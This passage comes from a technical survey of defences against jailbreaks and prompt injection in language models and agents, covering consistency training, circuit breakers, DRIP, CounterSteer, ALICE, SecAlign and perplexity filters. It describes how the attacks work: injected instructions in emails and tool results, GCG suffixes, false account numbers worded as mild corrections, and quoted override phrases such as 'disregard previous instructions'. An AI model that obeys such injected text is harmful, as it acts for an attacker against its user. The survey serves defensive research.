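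This fits their explanation, but other things changed between the two papers. The later models were trained against rewritten requests instead of added scenarios, on roughly a tenth as many pairs, with ordinary prompts mixed in. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

To find what ACT had taught the models, Shah and colleagues subtracted the original model's representations at the shared tokens from those of the ACT model and averaged the differences to get one direction per layer. Adding that direction to the original Qwen3-8B while it ran made it refuse nearly all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model made that model comply with most of them. Adding it at moderate strength caused almost no refusals of harmless prompts, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of them. The effect was equally clear on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models.

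So a good part of the training seems to push the model towards refusal when a prompt resembles a disguised harmful request. That makes sense, since the model should refuse the plain version in every harmful pair. But this falls short of the original idea, because the model doesn't have to work out which plain request a disguised one corresponds to. A push in one direction also couldn't repair altered user instructions, because each one needs a different response.

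### Injections, and the step to agents

Shah and colleagues trained against injections by pairing a document that contains an injection with the same document without it. A model that computes the same thing for both has ignored the injection.

The training worked very well against fixed attacks on three of the five models. AlpacaFarm is a set of single-turn tasks in which the attacker tries to make the reply begin with "Hacked!". On these tasks, ACT cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 64.8% to 0.7%, and BCT cut it to 2.5%. Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B still had double-digit rates with either method.

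The protection weakened greatly when Shah and colleagues trained an attacker against each defended model and counted a case as lost if any of eight attempts succeeded. Qwen3-8B's ASR was then 59.3% with ACT and 94.4% with BCT, though part of the rise from 0.7% comes from allowing eight attempts. With ACT, the ASR was between 37% and 63% on four models. Neither method helped on Gemma-4-E4B, where the ASR was 96% or more. BCT had a lower ASR than ACT on Phi-4-reasoning, but that model's accuracy on one set of clean tasks had fallen from 69.6% to 6.7%.

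Neither paper tested an agent. Irpan and colleagues worked with chat prompts, and Shah and colleagues note that consistency training had not yet been directly tested against injections in tool results and retrieved documents.

It isn't obvious how ACT would apply to agents. If two agent inputs differ only in the wording of the user's request, they share all the actions and tool results that follow it. That could be thousands of tokens instead of six, and matching representations across all of them is a much stricter requirement. Rewording the request may also change the agent's first action, after which the two histories contain different text and no longer form a matching pair to train on.

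### Text agents across prompt formats

An earlier experiment aligned representations in agents, though the models were tiny by current standards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained text agents by trial and error to explore a grid world and do household tasks. They presented the same information (the goal, the surroundings, the inventory and the possible actions) in four formats: separate lines, the same lines in another order, text between tags, and ordinary prose. In the worst cases, agents trained on one format lost 30% or more of their success on another.

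Their representations show why. In a 78-million-parameter model trained on one format, the vectors reflected the layout far more than the content. Two different household situations in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.991, while the same situation in two formats had a similarity of 0.382. Training on all four formats left this almost unchanged.

Aissi and colleagues then added a contrastive loss, which penalises the model unless its representations of the same situation in two formats are closer together, by a set margin, than its representations of two different situations. Similarity across formats rose to 0.806, and similarity between different situations fell to 0.907. Layout therefore still affected the representations more than content did, but the gap was much smaller.

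The 78-million-parameter agent trained with the contrastive loss practised tasks in only one format and learned three others through the added loss. On a fifth format that no agent had seen, it completed 92% of household tasks, compared with 77% for an agent that had practised in all four formats. The gains for the two larger models were 6 and 10 points, and the 6-point gain is within the variation between training runs. These results are the best evidence that explicit alignment can give an agent a benefit that varied examples don't.

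### Robots trained on paraphrases

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) reports contrary results from a study that mainly used OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters. Each published LIBERO version of OpenVLA was trained on ten instructions, one fixed string per task, and researchers normally test it on the same ten strings. On LIBERO Spatial, it succeeded 85.6% of the time with those strings and 47.6% of the time with paraphrases.

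Li and colleagues first tried to fix this without training. They gave the model several wordings of the instruction at every step and carried out the action closest to all the others, a kind of majority vote. A short calculation shows when such methods can help. Write the action that the model proposes for wording $k$ as $a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $a^*$ is a correct action, $b_k$ a systematic error caused by the wording, and $\varepsilon_k$ random noise. For the average $\bar{A}$ of $K$ proposals, the expected squared error is

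$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \bar{A} - a^*\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \Big\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon_k\rVert^2$$

A vote among three paraphrases succeeded 53.2% of the time, hardly better than a single paraphrase. Including the original instruction in the vote raised this to 68.8%, still worse than using the original alone. Adding more wordings reduces random error but not errors the paraphrases share, and these paraphrases evidently erred in a similar direction.

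The researchers kept the demonstrations and the correct robot actions but replaced each instruction with one of 210 paraphrases, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA for about an hour. They gave a control model the same extra training with the original instructions.

| Version of OpenVLA | Original instruction | Paraphrase | Paraphrase withheld from training | Another task's instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
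| Before extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Control | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | Not reported |

The paraphrase-trained model did as well on new phrasings as on the originals. In the control, more training on the same ten strings barely helped, which shows that the variety of instructions made the difference. The new model also handled typing errors better, although its training had not included any. They lowered its score by 6.8 points, compared with 28.8 for the original model. A second training run gave similar results, as did the same method on the Goal tasks.

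Li and colleagues also added an explicit consistency term, which penalizes the difference between two probability distributions, but it brought no measurable gain over training on paraphrases alone. The paper reports this result in a single sentence, and it supports only a limited conclusion. Training on paraphrases had already eliminated the loss, so the extra term had almost nothing left to improve. The term also applied only to outputs, so the result doesn't show whether matching representations would help a robot. Still, paraphrases were enough for this problem, and anyone who proposes the more elaborate method for robots now has to find a case where paraphrases fall short.

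It is unclear why the two agent studies disagree. The text agents may have seen too few formats (four) to learn that the format doesn't matter, whereas the robot model saw about twenty phrasings of each task.

### Where the robot loses the task

*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, published two months before the study by Li and colleagues, disputes that more phrasings are the right remedy. It claims that the language part of a robot model retains the correct task when someone rewords the instruction, but that the task gets lost on the way to the action part.

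The first test compared the action a model chose for a paraphrase with the actions it chose, in exactly the same scene, for each of the ten original Goal instructions. If the paraphrase had left the model with no information about the task, the closest action would have come from the correct original instruction 10% of the time, by chance. It did so 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA and 94.1% for π0.5.

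The researchers then ran VLA-Adapter on paraphrases and replaced the language features with those from the original instruction just before the last block of the action part. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. This experiment is similar to the overwriting experiment on sycophancy, and it shows that the differences in the features cause the failures. It doesn't show that the paraphrase's own features still contained the task, because the replacement features already contained it.

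A third experiment is more convincing evidence that the features of a paraphrase still contain the task. From eight of the ten tasks, the researchers estimated 32 directions in which the features of paraphrases differ from those of the originals. They removed these directions from the features of the other two tasks and added nothing in their place. In 20 trial episodes, the success rate rose from 55% to 90%. Removing 32 random directions did not bring the actions any closer to the original ones. The sample is small, but the robot can only have got the task from the paraphrase, since nothing was added.

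Semantic re-binding, the fix proposed for VLA-Adapter, sends the instruction to a separate frozen text encoder (T5) that does not receive the camera image. It gives the model's own language part the fixed sentence "perform the task" and retrains the action part from scratch on the original instructions alone. On the LIBERO-Para rewordings, VLA-Adapter's success rate rose from 46.8% to 70.9%. Adding T5 while still giving the instruction to the language part yielded only 47.3%, so the gain came from withholding the instruction from that part. A variant of the method raised SmolVLA from 4.5% to 49.1%. π0.5, which had trained on far more varied data, gained only two percentage points.

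This supports part of the case for alignment. If the task is present but a shift in the features hides it from the action part, training that cancels the shift should work. But 70.9% is well below the 98.0% that the modified VLA-Adapter reached on original instructions. LIBERO-Para also changes the names of objects, while Li and colleagues told their paraphrasing model to preserve every object, so the two remedies were not tested on the same kinds of rewording.

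### Paraphrases without text

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, propose latent adversarial paraphrasing, a training method meant to work without written paraphrases. They found that the paraphrase on which a chat model does worst tends to lie further from the original in representation space, though the link is loose (a rank correlation of 0.36 between distance and drop in quality). In their method, an inner loop searches for the largest shift in the model's hidden states that leaves its loss on the desired response almost unchanged. An outer loop then trains the model to respond well despite this shift, which stands in for a paraphrase.

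This method comes closest to training without a list of rewordings, but the measured gain is modest. On 100 chat requests with ten paraphrases each, the win rate on the worst paraphrase rose by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The method also assumes that shifting a vector preserves the meaning if the loss barely changes, and nobody can check this by reading the shifted vector.

### When two requests become one

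Training that pulls the representations of paraphrases together can also pull together instructions for different tasks. Suppose a robot model represents each instruction as a point in a plane (the numbers are invented). "Put the bowl on the stove" lies at (1.0, 0.0), and a paraphrase of it lies at (0.6, 0.3). A different task, "put the bowl on the plate", lies at (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance from the original to its paraphrase is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, but the squared distance to the different task is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Any training that pulls neighbours together will merge the two tasks before it merges the original with its paraphrase.

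ACT pulls together only the pairs that the researchers chose, but all instructions pass through the same weights, so moving one point tends to move others. Suppose the model learns to ignore the direction in which the paraphrase differs from the original. Each point then keeps only its position along the perpendicular direction, (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.60 for both the original and the paraphrase and 0.64 for the different task. The paraphrase now matches the original exactly, but the distance between the two tasks has shrunk from 0.28 to 0.04, so a little noise could make the robot confuse them.

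The contrastive loss counters this by pushing the representations of different situations apart. The ordinary prompts in Shah and colleagues' training have a similar effect because they keep the representations of other requests where they were.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) report an extreme case of merging in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. They studied MedGemma-4B, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and sometimes changes its answer when a question is reworded. They first trained it only to give matching answers to a question and its paraphrase. The model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than random guessing.

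They prevented this with a second term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p') + D_{\text{KL}}(p'\,\Vert\,p)\right] + \lambda\left[-\log p(y) - \log p'(y)\right]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the model's yes-or-no probabilities for the question and its paraphrase, $y$ is the correct answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution departs from another. The first bracket is zero whenever the two distributions agree, even if both are wrong, while the second is small only if both are right. With $\lambda = 1$, contradictions fell from 23 to 7 in 158 questions, and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 82.3%. However, this method requires correct answers, which consistency training was supposed to make unnecessary.

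ACT and BCT avoid this particular collapse because their targets come from a frozen model, and a model that said "Yes" to everything would miss most of them. In the MedGemma experiment, training could change both sides of the comparison, and the model learned the easiest way to make them match, which was to say "Yes" to everything. The robot training by Li and colleagues was also protected, because the demonstrations supplied the correct action for every paraphrase.

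In robots the danger is harder to see, because a robot that ignores its instruction will look robust to rewording. Li and colleagues tested for this by giving robots the instruction for another task in the same scene. On LIBERO Object, OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger variant of OpenVLA, still fetched the original task's object 96% of the time when the instruction named a different one, because the scene alone revealed the task. Paraphrases did it no measurable harm there. On Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, it never completed the original task when given the wrong instruction, and paraphrases lowered its success rate by 10.4 points. The paraphrase-trained OpenVLA completed the original task less than 3% of the time when given a wrong instruction, which indicates that it wasn't ignoring its instructions.

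That test catches a robot that ignores its instructions altogether, but it may miss one that has learned to overlook a particular word. This could happen if some of the training pairs don't match in meaning. A language model had approved all the paraphrases in the study as equivalent to the originals, yet one of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 used for testing changed the task. Leaving these out made little difference to the measured losses. In training, though, each such pair teaches the robot to do one task when the instruction describes another. A developer who turned attacks like SABER's into training pairs would run the same risk. A robot that learned to read "the blue mug" as "the red mug" would resist the attack, but it would also bring the red mug to a user who wanted the blue one.

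## Redirecting internal representations when an instruction is hostile

An attacker can word the same hostile instruction in endless ways, and no training set will contain them all. But every version has to end in the same act, such as a payment to the attacker's account. If a model passes through similar internal states whenever it is about to follow the instruction, a defence could act on those states regardless of the wording. Representation redirecting uses this idea to move the model's representations away from the hostile instruction or back towards the user's task.

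Redirecting internal representations works only if a hostile instruction produces similar states across different wordings and changing those states changes what the model does. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second, since a state can reliably accompany a decision without causing it.

### Circuit breakers

Much of the later work builds on circuit breakers, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) developed to stop chat models from complying with harmful requests. The method needs only examples of harmful responses, not the plain version of each disguised request that consistency training requires. The researchers removed the requests that led to these responses, because a model that read the request might refuse and never enter the harmful state. They also collected ordinary conversations and some refusals, on which the model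 should not change.

Let $h$ be a representation in the frozen original model and $h'$ the representation of the same text in the model being trained. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{harm}}, h'_{\text{harm}})\big) + c_r \left\lVert h_{\text{ok}} - h'_{\text{ok}} \right\rVert$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training rotates the new harmful representation until it is at right angles to the old one, where the cosine and the first term are both 0. The second term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to the original ones. Its weight $c_r$ starts at zero and grows until it equals $c_s$. If the trained model begins a harmful response, its internal state becomes useless for continuing, and it tends to produce nonsense.

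Zou and colleagues tested two chat models under nine kinds of attack and with no attack. The defense reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with almost no loss on a test of conversation quality. The protection still depended partly on wording. On Mistral, the most successful remaining attack was PAIR, which rewrites prompts. Its success rate fell from 69.5% to 23.3%.

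When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm, such as cybercrime, and tested them on another, the protection depended largely on how similar the two categories were. Circuit breakers therefore need a list of harms instead of a list of attacks. This helps with a chat model, because there are far fewer kinds of harm than ways to ask for it. The method suits injections less well, because it targets content that a model should never produce. An assistant that makes payments is supposed to make them, and an injected payment to a stranger is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it.

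The experiment with agents used 100 requests for harmful function calls, in areas such as fraud and disinformation. Llama 3 8B received these requests with descriptions of the functions. Circuit breakers reduced harmful calls by 83–84%, even when the software forced the model to begin its response with a function's name. The model's score on a standard test of function calling stayed about the same. But the requests were undisguised, and the model only had to decide whether to make a call. It never read a tool's result, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewriting attacks on an agent that works in steps.

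An embedding attack searches for input vectors, rather than words, that make the model begin with a compliant reply. In tests by Zou and colleagues, one such attack succeeded 9.6% of the time on the protected Llama model. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, cite later work by Schwinn and Geisler and report that circuit breakers are less effective against embedding attacks than against text attacks. Nobody can send arbitrary vectors in an email, so this is not a practical threat to an agent that someone else runs. But it suggests that the harmful ability is still in the model and that training has only blocked the usual ways of eliciting it.

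Simko and colleagues also describe a strong text attack that gets past circuit breakers according to an automatic judge, though the responses later start to stutter and are mostly unusable. The stuttering may be less reassuring for an agent, because a harmful tool call can be a single line that is complete before the stuttering begins.

### Separating harmful from harmless

Circuit breakers push harmful representations away from where they were, but nothing in the loss says where they should go. They could land near the representations of harmless text, or scatter. Simko and colleagues deal with this by using a triplet loss, which compares distances. For a harmful example it is

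$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h'_{\text{harm}}, \bar{h}') - d(h'_{\text{harm}}, h_{\text{harm}}) + m\big)$$

where $\bar{h}'$ is the average of the new harmful representations, $d$ a distance and $m$ a margin. The loss reaches zero once the new representation is closer to that average than to its old position by at least $m$. With a margin of 0.5 and distances of 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the loss is 0.2, and moving 0.2 closer to the average removes it. A matching term for harmless examples keeps them close to their old positions and away from the harmful average. The harmful representations therefore gather in one region, where the model can learn a uniform reaction such as a refusal.

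The method also changes how researchers find harmful states. Plain harmful requests mostly trigger refusals, so they reveal little about the states that produce harmful responses. Simko and colleagues insert a small attacking network between two layers of the model, train it to make the model produce harmful responses, and retrain it as the defence improves. The defence then learns from the harmful states that are hardest to tell from harmless ones.

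They report an attack success rate of 5% for embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B, compared with 29% with earlier defences of this kind. They tested only chat models (Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) and only harmful requests, so the method has the same gap for injections as circuit breakers.

### Taking the force out of instructions in data

An injected sentence may be harmless in itself, but the model treats it as an instruction when it is part of the data. In *DRIP*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to remove only the sentence's role as an instruction. If a user asks the model to rewrite a paragraph in modern English and the paragraph contains a request to name the river that runs through London, the model should modernise the request along with everything else and not answer it.

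DRIP changes the vector of each data token before it enters the first layer. If $e$ is the token's original vector, the model receives

$$e' = e + (eW + b)$$

where training sets the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$. The user's own instruction passes through unedited. Because the shift depends on the token, words that often give orders can move a long way while others hardly move. Some of the largest shifts did fall on phrases such as "disregard previous instructions". But DRIP makes this edit before the model has related a word to its neighbours, so "pay" gets much the same treatment in a hostile sentence as in a harmless one. The later layers still have to do the rest.

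Liu and colleagues train the edit with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that compares a good response with a bad one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}} \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid p)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid p)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt with the injection, $\pi$ the probability that the trained model gives a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ a constant. The loss falls as the good response, which does the user's task, gains probability relative to the bad one, which obeys the injection. In the training data, a sentence that appears as an injection in one example appears as the user's real instruction in another, so the model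 can't succeed by ignoring particular sentences.

Just before the model chooses each token, DRIP also averages the model's current state with its state at the last token of the user's instruction. This gives the instruction a route to the output that the data can't block.

Most of the tests used single-turn tasks on two models, LLaMA-8B and Mistral-7B. One attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model follow an injection when added to it. On LLaMA-8B, GCG succeeded 98.1% of the time without a defence and 1.1% with DRIP. Liu and colleagues measured 66.7% for SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses DPO without editing representations. That figure may overstate SecAlign's vulnerability, since its developers later measured 28.8% on a similar Llama model.

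The ablations suggest that much of the resistance to GCG comes from the direct route from instruction to output, while the token-wise edit seems to preserve usefulness. When the researchers removed the direct route, GCG's success rate rose from 1.1% to 62.8%. When they kept that route but replaced the token-wise edit with a single shift for all data tokens, the attack never succeeded, but the quality of ordinary responses fell, from a win rate of 83.9% to 76.7%.

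DRIP's closest test to a real agent setting used InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 simulated cases in which a tool's result contains an injection. DRIP cut the attack success rate on LLaMA-8B from 64.2% to 0.5%, but SecAlign cut it to zero. The attacks also opened with a conspicuous demand to ignore all previous instructions, unlike injections worded to pass as ordinary text.

### Steering a model while it runs

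*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) looks for a direction in a model's representations that corresponds to treating text as an instruction, and subtracts it whenever the agent reads a tool's result. The method does not change the model's weights.

To find the direction, he runs pairs of episodes that differ in features of the injection, such as how much authority it claims. He averages the representations of the injections the model followed, does the same for those it resisted, and takes the difference. To pass a causal test, the direction must make the model follow fewer injections when subtracted and more when added, without stopping the model from acting at all. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the attack success rate from 13.5% to 55.8%.

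Most candidates failed, including one direction that cleanly separated successful from unsuccessful attacks. Steering along it left ASR at about 30%, as before. Russinovich concludes that the direction reflected the outcome of the decision but played no part in making it. This is the best evidence that a classifier's ability to read attacks from a model's activations is not enough to justify a redirecting method.

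In use, the method replaces the representation $h$ of every token in a tool's result, at three chosen layers, with

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d} \rVert}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction with length 1, $\sigma$ the typical spread of representations along it, and $\alpha$ the strength. The fraction restores the original length, so the edit turns the vector without shrinking or stretching it. If $h$ is (3, 4) and the software subtracts (2, 0), the result is (1, 4), which it rescales to about (1.21, 4.85) to restore the length of 5.

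CounterSteer applies its edit to all tool results, hostile or not, so any side effects reach every document the agent reads. *ICON* (2026) takes the other approach and intervenes only after a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's representations as input) detects an attack. This spares harmless text, but an attacker can try to fool the probe. CounterSteer avoids that weakness because it doesn't rely on detection.

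Russinovich tested working agents on 180 of AgentDojo's 629 original cases. The table gives clean utility as a percentage of the undefended model's.

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR, CounterSteer | Clean utility retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% |

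The last row means little, because that model completed only about a quarter of the clean tasks to begin with. On gpt-oss-20b, attacks still worked only in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. CounterSteer was not meant to cover those tasks, and it is hard to see how any method that separates instructions from data could. In the other 141 cases, no attack succeeded, compared with 39% before.

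Steering with a random vector of the same size as the fitted one is a useful control, since any large disturbance might stop a model from following an injection. On one set of attacks, the attack success rate was 19.1% with random steering and 2.6% with the fitted direction. In some runs, random vectors reduced utility at least as much as the fitted direction did, so much of the utility loss comes from disturbing the model at all.

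CounterSteer remained fairly effective when the attacker adapted. AutoDojo, a program that repeatedly rewrites each injection against the defended agent, succeeded 67.3% of the time on undefended gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% with CounterSteer. The figures for Qwen3-30B were 73.0% and 18.8%.

### Where the decision is made

Suppose the woman's assistant opens the right bill and calls the right payment tool, but uses an account number that the attacker put in the email. Russinovich calls this parameter manipulation, and it is CounterSteer's main weakness. He tried 24 wordings of the attack in each of 18 such cases on gpt-oss-20b, and at least one wording succeeded in 13 cases. When he ran a similar search for wordings that made the agent call a tool the attacker chose, he found one in 3 of 18 cases.

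To find out why, he trained probes to predict from the model's representations whether it would adopt the false value. While the model was reading, the probes did barely better than chance. When it wrote the value into the tool call, they ranked a successful attack above a failed one 82–90% of the time. Between those two points, the model tended to quote the injected sentence in its own reasoning and then use it, and CounterSteer doesn't edit text the model has written itself. Steering the model while it wrote made no detectable difference (4 successes in 65 cases, compared with 5 without it).

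The most successful injections were worded as mild corrections. Steering reduced the success rate of injections by 65–79% when they claimed authority, but by only 34% when they were plainly worded. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the winning injection under AutoDojo was a false line in a bill that contained no command.

The case for redirecting assumes that an attacker can change an instruction's wording but not the internal state the model needs to obey it. An attacker who rewords the instruction until it reads as information may change that state as well, because the model then takes the bill as fact instead of following an instruction.

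### Returning the agent to the user's task

ALICE is a redirecting method designed for agents from the start. *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness* (abstract on the ICML website) describes it as a LoRA adapter that moves the activations that produce the model's output back towards the user's original task.

The training data consists of pairs of agent histories. In one, the agent obeys an injected instruction and makes a harmful series of tool calls. The other differs only in the injected instruction, and the agent does what the user asked. Training moves the representation of the harmful history onto that of the harmless one, according to *ALICE adapters*, memo-ozdincer's download page for the trained adapters. For Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter covers layers 30 to 55.

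This choice of target matters more for an agent than for a chat model. A circuit breaker only has to disrupt a harmful response, but an agent that encounters an injection must still complete the user's task, such as paying a bill. The developers also built a version that makes harmful representations orthogonal to the original ones, as circuit breakers do. memo-ozdincer's *ODILE* describes this version as refusing injected instructions while leaving ordinary behaviour intact. But the ALICE page reports that its utility under attack collapsed, and recommends ALICE instead.

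On AgentDojo with Llama-3.3-70B, ALICE lowered the average ASR over 13 attacks from 14.04% to 0.31%. Utility under attack fell from 43.9% to 41.7%. Clean utility, reported on the download page but not in the abstract, fell from 59.9% to 53.6%, so the agent completed about a tenth fewer tasks when it wasn't under attack. On five smaller Llama and Qwen models, ASR was at most 0.6% in every test.

An average over 13 attacks can hide a strong one. It would still be 0.31% if one attack succeeded 4% of the time and the other twelve never did. More importantly, neither the abstract nor the download page describes an attack adjusted against ALICE. The download page mentions "engineered attacks", which could mean attacks designed in advance. Until someone trains or searches for an attack against the finished adapter, 0.31% is a result for static attacks. The paper was also still under review when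 the adapters appeared.

### Compared with training on preferred outputs

SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign are designed to produce the same behaviour as DRIP without modifying representations directly. They use the same DPO loss, with the same kinds of good and bad response.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B. It stopped every injection in AgentDojo, but the agent could complete only 6.2% of clean tasks. Part of the cause was that SecAlign had always placed the training injections at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. At the start of an agent's work, the last instruction is the user's request, and the model gave an empty response to it. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) describe similar breakdowns in tool use among models trained to resist injections and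 argue that such training systematically destroys an agent's competence.

Meta-SecAlign suggests that the damage is avoidable. Chen and colleagues put about half of the injections at the beginning of the data and used the undefended model's response to the same input without the injection as the good response. Output-based consistency training has the same target, and DPO adds a bad response to avoid. When the responses were self-generated both with and without varied positions, varying the injection's position raised AgentDojo utility from 15.5% to 84.5%.

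ALICE and Meta-SecAlign can be compared on the same model, because the undefended results in the two studies almost match.

| Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo | ASR | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, ALICE study | 14.04% | 59.9% | 43.9% |
| ALICE | 0.31% | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| Undefended, Meta-SecAlign study | 14.7% | 59.8% | 43.4% |
| SecAlign | 0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.9% | 84.5% | 79.5% |

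ALICE stopped slightly more attacks, though the two studies may not have used the same ones. Meta-SecAlign completed far more tasks, but most of that gain was unrelated to security. The undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept starting over, and the training fixed both faults, for reasons Chen and colleagues could not establish. On three other models, Meta-SecAlign lowered clean utility by 1 to 2 points, less than the 6.3 points ALICE lost on the Llama model. Meta-SecAlign was trained on ordinary instruction-following examples, without agent histories, and the protection carried over to agents that call tools or browse the web.

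Russinovich compared SecAlign with CounterSteer more directly by training gpt-oss-20b with SecAlign and running both defences in the same software. On AgentDojo, 9 of 180 attacks succeeded against SecAlign and 12 against CounterSteer, a difference that chance could easily explain, and both kept about 90% of clean utility in this set of runs. SecAlign did much better against parameter manipulation. The search that succeeded in 13 of 18 cases against CounterSteer succeeded in only one against SecAlign, although SecAlign had been trained on the same families of wording.

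Nothing here shows that working on representations makes an agent safer than training on outputs does. The strongest sign that it might comes from Shah and colleagues' tests on reasoning models. Matching representations resisted adaptive injections better than matching outputs on most of the models, but the tasks were single-turn. CounterSteer's practical advantages are that it needs no retraining and adds no measurable delay. Russinovich could fit it to a model in one to two and a half hours of computing, though the tests took longer. These advantages could be decisive for a company that already runs an open model and doesn't want to maintain its own version of the weights.

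Training on outputs has not solved the problem either. When Chen and colleagues used GCG against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model on single-turn tasks, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% without a defence. They acknowledge that search-based attacks and trained attackers also get past the defence.

### What redirecting depends on

All of these methods need access to the model's internals. A company that uses a closed model through an API can't install an adapter or subtract a vector from the model's activations, so it depends on the provider to do so. Preference training has the same limitation.

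These methods also depend on their training examples, as the results for circuit breakers and CounterSteer show, even though they were meant to remove the need for a list of wordings. ALICE's pairs presumably have gaps too, but nobody has reported where they are.

Steering can also make the agent worse at using what it reads. When Russinovich placed ordinary test questions inside steered text, gpt-oss-20b did as well as before on school mathematics but lost 10.8 points on multiple-choice questions and 15.2 points on following detailed instructions. This loss might appear when an assistant has to reason through a long contract, though it may never appear when the assistant only has to find a number in an email.

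DRIP, CounterSteer and Meta-SecAlign rely on the software to mark which text came from outside. If the woman copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into her own message, or an attacker alters her request before it reaches the model, they treat that text as hers. CounterSteer would leave the altered words untouched, and ALICE is designed to return the agent to whatever task the user's message contains. DRIP's direct route from instruction to output would give the attacker's version extra weight. A circuit breaker might still help, but only if the altered request led to something the model should refuse anyone.

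## Blocking suspicious input with classifiers and fluency tests

A company that rents a closed model still controls the software that sends text to it. The company can add an input filter to this software to score each email or web page and block or flag the text if its score passes a threshold.

Filters have strong practical advantages. One filter can protect many different agents, and because it doesn't change their weights, it can't cause the kind of breakdown in tool use that SecAlign's training caused. The classifiers are also small. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, developers can fine-tune that model without a GPU, so a company could plausibly update its filter the same day it discovers a new attack. A filter can also log every text it blocks, along with the score, for investigators to read later, whereas an adapter that steers a model away from an injection leaves no such record.

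### Testing whether text is fluent

The simplest filters measure perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

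Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, rejected any prompt whose log perplexity exceeded a threshold. In a second version, they divided the prompt into windows and rejected it if any window's log perplexity was too high, so that a short garbled string would be caught even in a page of normal prose.

Fluency tests suit attacks such as GCG, whose search for effective tokens usually produces gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites earlier tests by Alon and Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. An attacker can make the search favor fluent text as well, but this weakens the attack. When Jain and colleagues pushed fluency as far as they could without making the attack ineffective, almost all the prompts passed a test of the whole text, but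 only 20% passed a test that checked the text one window at a time.

However, perplexity is a poor measure of meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports perplexity scores from GPT-2, an early language model, for three short sentences. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. A filter that blocks scores above 1,000 would stop the harmless typo but allow the sentence with the opposite meaning.

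Genuine documents also vary widely in perplexity. *Someone Hid It* (2026) examines documents that an attacker has altered so that a search system will retrieve them. The changes raised the perplexity of every altered document, but in collections of about 50,000 documents, none scored higher than the highest-scoring genuine document, and most ranked outside the top 100. Deleting the 100 documents with the highest perplexity would therefore remove genuine text and miss most of the altered documents.

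### Learning what attacks look like

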